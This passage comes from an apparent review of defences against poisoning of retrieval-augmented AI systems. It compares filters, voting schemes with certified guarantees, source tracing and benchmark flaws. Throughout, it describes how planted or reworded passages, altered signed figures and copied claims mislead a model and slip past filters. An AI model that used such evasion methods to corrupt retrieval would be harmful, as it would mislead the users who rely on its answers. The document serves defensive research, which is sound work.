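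A list of approved documents does not protect against someone who is allowed to change them. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) considers an employee who alters one figure in a government document and signs the new version. The signature is valid, and the change hardly affects the embedding. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the cosine similarity between the two passages was 0.9998. Filters that compare embeddings would likewise detect almost no difference between 20,000 and 5,000 litres.

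RAGShield extracts the figures themselves and compares them with figures for the same quantity in other sources. It caught all 430 altered figures in a test based on US tax documents, while defences that used embeddings missed 79 to 90% of them. The method relies on 120 patterns written for government text, so it would need new ones for household plumbing. It also marks a figure as verified when enough entries from other sources agree, without checking where those sources got it. It could therefore mark the blog's 20,000 litres as verified if a few household-tips sites had copied it.

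Search tools that cover the open web can't wait for someone to approve every page. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let new documents appear at once but hid any that had not passed an automatic check by a deadline. When the checks ran late, the deadline cut the median number of times the retriever returned planted items from 34 to 7.

Checking every document before showing it avoided this exposure, but honest documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of about 3 milliseconds. Few users would mind that delay, but it would be much longer if a person had to confirm something like how much a tap drips. The deadline also temporarily hid honest documents whose checks were late, and a false document that passed its check stayed visible.

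### Filtering retrieved passages

A system that retrieves a false document can still discard it before answering. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto et al., 2026) uses three filters to do this. The first embeds the retrieved passages with a second encoder, groups them and keeps the largest group. The second removes passages whose opening words nearly repeat the user's question, as poisoned passages do in many laboratory attacks. In the third, a language model answers from memory and removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update.

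With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the filters reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. The default version runs the third filter only when the first two disagree and adds about 12 milliseconds per question. On Natural Questions, accuracy under attack was within 2 percentage points of its level without an attack. On HotpotQA it was 16 points lower, because the third filter also removed unpoisoned passages that the model needed to combine.

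Attackers who reworded their texts to avoid the second filter succeeded on 32% of the Natural Questions items. Running the third filter every time reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which is too slow for ordinary search.

An honest mistake would get past these filters more easily than most attacks would. The blog's author had no reason to repeat a question word for word, and few models have firmly learned a figure for how much a tap drips that the page could contradict.

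### Taking a vote

Another approach is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. One false passage, however persuasive, can then change only one of the answers. RobustRAG, an early system of this kind, combines keywords from the separate answers, though a plain vote is easier to understand.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages. Eight lead to answer A, one leads to B and one gives no answer. A's margin is 8 − 1 = 7. The worst an attacker can do with one planted passage is to displace a passage that supports A and add a vote for B, which reduces the margin by two:

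| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | No answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

Answer A still wins after any three replacements but can lose after four. In general, an answer with margin m still wins after r replacements if 2r < m. This is called a certified guarantee because it follows from arithmetic and holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

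The guarantee holds only if the correct answer has a large enough lead in the vote to start with. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment, planted passages filled nearly the whole context, so a vote would have confirmed the false answer. Patil points out a similar problem with altered figures. Often only one retrieved passage gives the figure, so no other passage can outvote it.

One response is to decline to answer in such cases. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) has a language model decide whether the evidence is sufficient and instructs it to reject any answer that rests on a single document. This would stop the assistant from relying on the blog alone, but also from relying on the only page whose author had measured a dripping tap.

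Voting also takes more computation, since ten passages require at least ten separate answers. It works badly when the answer has to combine facts from several passages. Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, and the attack success rate was 1% but accuracy was only 5%. They used a strict setting for the vote, and a looser one would raise accuracy but let more attacks succeed.

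### When the honest passages are copies

The guarantee protects whatever answer the majority gives, so it can protect an error against correction. Suppose A is 20,000 litres, and the eight passages that support it are from household-tips pages that all copied the blog. B is 5,000 litres, from the one page whose author measured a drip. The wrong answer wins by eight votes to one, even though no one has attacked the system. If three people then publish accurate measurements and their pages replace three of the copies, the wrong answer still wins by five votes to four.

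To count the eight copies as one source, the system has to recognise that they are copies. Each figure would then have one vote, and the system could reasonably tell the user that the sources disagree.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested how well filters recognise planted passages that make the same claim. A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-identical passages but none of the groups in which each passage had different wording. Comparing embeddings worked better on the reworded groups, but also flagged honest passages about the same topic:

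| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Missing the reworded groups matters because they were also more persuasive. When six of ten passages were planted, Qwen2.5 72B gave the planted answer 22.8% of the time if their wording varied and 4.0% of the time if they were nearly identical. The near-identical passages still did harm, since they mostly led the model to give no answer or a different wrong one.

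Bara's experiment showed that the wording of passages does not reliably indicate how many sources they really come from, so even a filter that recognised every similar passage would not solve the problem.

None of these methods groups passages by who made the original observation. Lee and Kim's filters group them by wording or meaning, and RAGShield separates them by the document they came from. The system by Xu, Zhou and colleagues records each item's source, version and batch, which shows how a document reached the corpus but not where its author found the claim.

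### Tracing the source of a wrong answer

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method for tracing a wrong answer to the phrase that caused it, so that the operator doesn't have to delete a whole page that may contain useful information. The method saves the question, the answer and the exact passages used. When a user reports an error, it masks small pieces of the suspicious passages, runs the question again and checks whether the error disappears.

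This method adds little work to ordinary answers beyond storing the records, but each investigation requires several more runs of the model. It also does nothing until someone notices an error. Few readers open the cited page, so a plausible wrong figure for a dripping tap might never lead to a complaint. Like the deletion test for citations, masking one copy at a time can fail when another retrieved page contains the same claim.

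*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a tool that looks for the planted answer before the model replies. TRACE calculates which words in each passage most affect how likely the model is to give an answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several passages and pass a second check. It took about one second per question on two small models, compared with 5 to 9 seconds for an earlier tracing method.

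With balanced settings, TRACE caught 88% of the poisoned sets of passages and raised false alarms on 13% of the honest ones. When the researchers chose 17 honest sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE detects agreement on an influential answer, and honest passages can also agree on one. Voting has the opposite weakness, because it counts all agreement as support. Neither method distinguishes agreement among separate authors from agreement among passages that one author wrote.

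### What the benchmarks reward

Many published filters have very low error rates in tests, but a filter can achieve this without recognising false claims. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. At least 8 used planted passages that contained the target question word for word. Another 5 used passages with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. A filter can respond to these features whether or not the passage is false, and a passage containing an honest mistake would usually lack them.

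Kumar and Sahaym removed the repeated question from the passages used in the PoisonedRAG experiments but left the false claim unchanged. The retriever still returned 93% of the altered passages. They then ran their own version of RAGuard, a published filter. Its miss rate, the share of planted passages it let through, rose from 0.191 to 0.763.

Researchers often summarise a filter's performance with AUROC, the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen planted passage a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 means every planted passage ranks above every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. But a working filter also needs a threshold above which it rejects a passage, and AUROC does not measure whether that threshold is well chosen.

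Suppose a filter rejects passages with a suspicion score above 0.5. Of 100 honest passages, 95 score 0.05 and 5 score 0.30, while every planted passage scores 0.20. The planted passages rank above 95% of the honest ones, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the filter rejects none of them. A threshold of 0.10 would catch them all and also reject 5% of the honest passages, but the operator would need examples of the new attack to know to set it there.

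Kumar and Sahaym found almost exactly this pattern in their own filter. After they changed the length of the planted passages, the filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but its miss rate at the chosen threshold was 0.986. At a threshold that rejected 5% of clean passages, the miss rate would have been 0.321.

The false-positive rate, the share of honest documents a defence rejects, is often missing too. Of the 21 evaluations, 12 did not report it at the setting the defence uses. This rate matters a great deal when planted documents are rare. RAGuard rejected 6.5% of honest passages in the test with the repeated question. If one retrieved passage in 10,000 were planted, it would reject about 800 honest passages for each planted one it caught. Without the repeated question, it would reject about 2,600 for each one caught.

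Error rates for other filters varied widely. The first stage of TrustRAG, which looks for clusters of similar passages, missed under 1% of the planted passages in a collection of financial documents but rejected 67% of the legitimate ones. A filter that looked for contradictions between passages rejected 42% of legitimate passages on average and took more than 7 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

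These tests were small, with 40 questions per collection, and most of the filters were new versions of published methods. Removing the repeated question did much less damage to filters that compare passages with one another. TrustRAG's miss rate rose only from 0 to 7%, and that of a similar filter, RAGDefender, from 4.5% to 17%. However, both benefit because PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages per question, and they would have no such group to find if there were only a single false page.

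### Wrong answers that a defence introduces

A defence that removes passages changes what the model reads, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Comparing only the averages with and without the defence can hide this, so Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared the answers question by question. They ran each question with and without planted text, and with and without the defence, while keeping everything else the same.

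With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses from Llama 3 8B. An adapted version of TrustRAG removed it from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others, so the total was still 60. A version of RobustRAG's keyword method removed it from 15 and introduced it in 15 others.

These counts only record whether the attacker's answer appeared in the response. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 responses that TrustRAG changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 apparent successes but only 6 of the 20 apparent failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore prevented 16 errors and introduced six.

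TrustRAG also did better than no defence when a language model judged all the responses. By this measure, the tested model endorsed the false answer in 35 responses without a defence, 11 with TrustRAG and 61 with an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. A developer who added such an instruction without testing it might wrongly think it had made the system safer.

TrustRAG had 11 endorsements, but its other 89 answers were not necessarily correct. On a separate set of 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, compared with 80 of the undefended system's. The defence may have made many answers vague. A vague answer about the width of an escape stair can be better than a confident error, but people would soon stop using an assistant that gave vague answers to most questions.

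The number of planted passages can also reverse a result. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retriever's scores. On HotpotQA, two of them caught 59 of 60 responses with the attacker's answer when there was one planted passage, but none of 96 when there were five, because the planted passages had become the normal pattern.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

Certified methods give defenders a stronger reply to these criticisms. If its assumptions hold, a proof applies whether or not the test passages had a giveaway, and it covers attackers who know how the defence works.

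*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to filtering. It runs the question through a separate language model, first alone and then with each retrieved passage, and records how each passage changes the model's internal state. It removes the part of the change that all the passages share, which mostly reflects the topic, and then finds a central point that a minority of outliers can't move far. It drops the passages furthest from this point and answers from at most half of the retrieved passages, rounded up.

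For ten passages, this takes eleven runs of the separate model and one run of the main model, which is much less computation than generating ten full answers if the separate model is small. Quan and colleagues report low attack success rates and competitive accuracy, even against attackers who knew the method but had no access to the separate model.

Quan and colleagues prove that the filter leaves only honest passages if planted passages make up less than half of the retrieved set, the honest passages lie close together, and every planted passage lies far enough from every honest one. The last condition is the hardest to rely on, because it assumes that false claims leave a recognisable trace in the model's internal state. They acknowledge that not every false document will do so.

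The simple vote needs no such condition, since its guarantee depends only on counting. But it has to answer from each passage separately, which made it weak on HotpotQA. *PRA-RAG* (2026) instead combines the embeddings of groups of passages and proves a limit on how far corrupted passages can shift the result, though it also relies on a majority.

These guarantees are useful when an attacker can plant only a few documents among many independent ones, but much less so when most of the honest authors have made or copied the same mistake. If eight pages repeat the blog's figure, the page with the real measurement is the outlier, and RAGSentinel might remove it before it reaches the model.

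### Following a claim to its data and checking for retractions

To counter amplification, Greenberg proposed that authors cite primary data for claims about results. An AI system could apply the same rule when it answers a question. It would follow the links or citations in each retrieved passage until it reached data or could trace them no further, and count all passages that led to the same data as one source. This would group passages by origin, as the vote requires. In the dripping-tap example, the system would find that eight pages lead back to one guess, and could tell the user.

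None of the defences described above traces a figure back to a measurement. RAGShield comes closest, because it checks a figure against other documents. Its results are good evidence that software can make this comparison, but they provide no evidence on whether it can do the tracing.

In their irrigation study, Puy and colleagues estimated that most citation paths for both the food figure and the water figure led to no data. A system that rejected every claim without traceable data would often have rejected both figures, although the team's own calculations broadly supported the water figure. Labelling such claims as untraced would be safer than removing them. Many web pages also give no source, so a search for the data would often end at the first page.

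Checking for retractions should be easier, because journals and databases record them. Systematic reviews are often published before any of the studies they include are retracted, but a search tool can check again every time someone asks a question.

When the tool cites a review, it would need to check the trials in the review as well as the review itself, because a review that includes a retracted trial usually remains in circulation without a correction. Ideally, it would also work out whether the review's conclusion depends on the retracted trials. A warning on every review with one retracted trial would produce many false alarms, since removing retracted trials usually leaves a result's direction and statistical significance unchanged.

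The system by Xu, Zhou and colleagues does part of this. When an operator withdraws a document, it can also hide other items recorded as coming from the same document, source or batch. They advise operators to match the scope to the evidence, because a narrow withdrawal can leave related false items visible and a broad one removes honest items. But the records don't cover documents by other authors who cited the withdrawn one, and those would matter most for a retracted trial.

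The experiment by He also included a small test of whether the system could tell which version of a document is in force. Building regulations change by amendment, so several official editions can give different values. Two questions required the system to identify the document a value belonged to, and it never named the governing one, even without planted text. He recommends that such systems state the document, edition and starting date behind each answer, and that a person verify any value on which safety depends.
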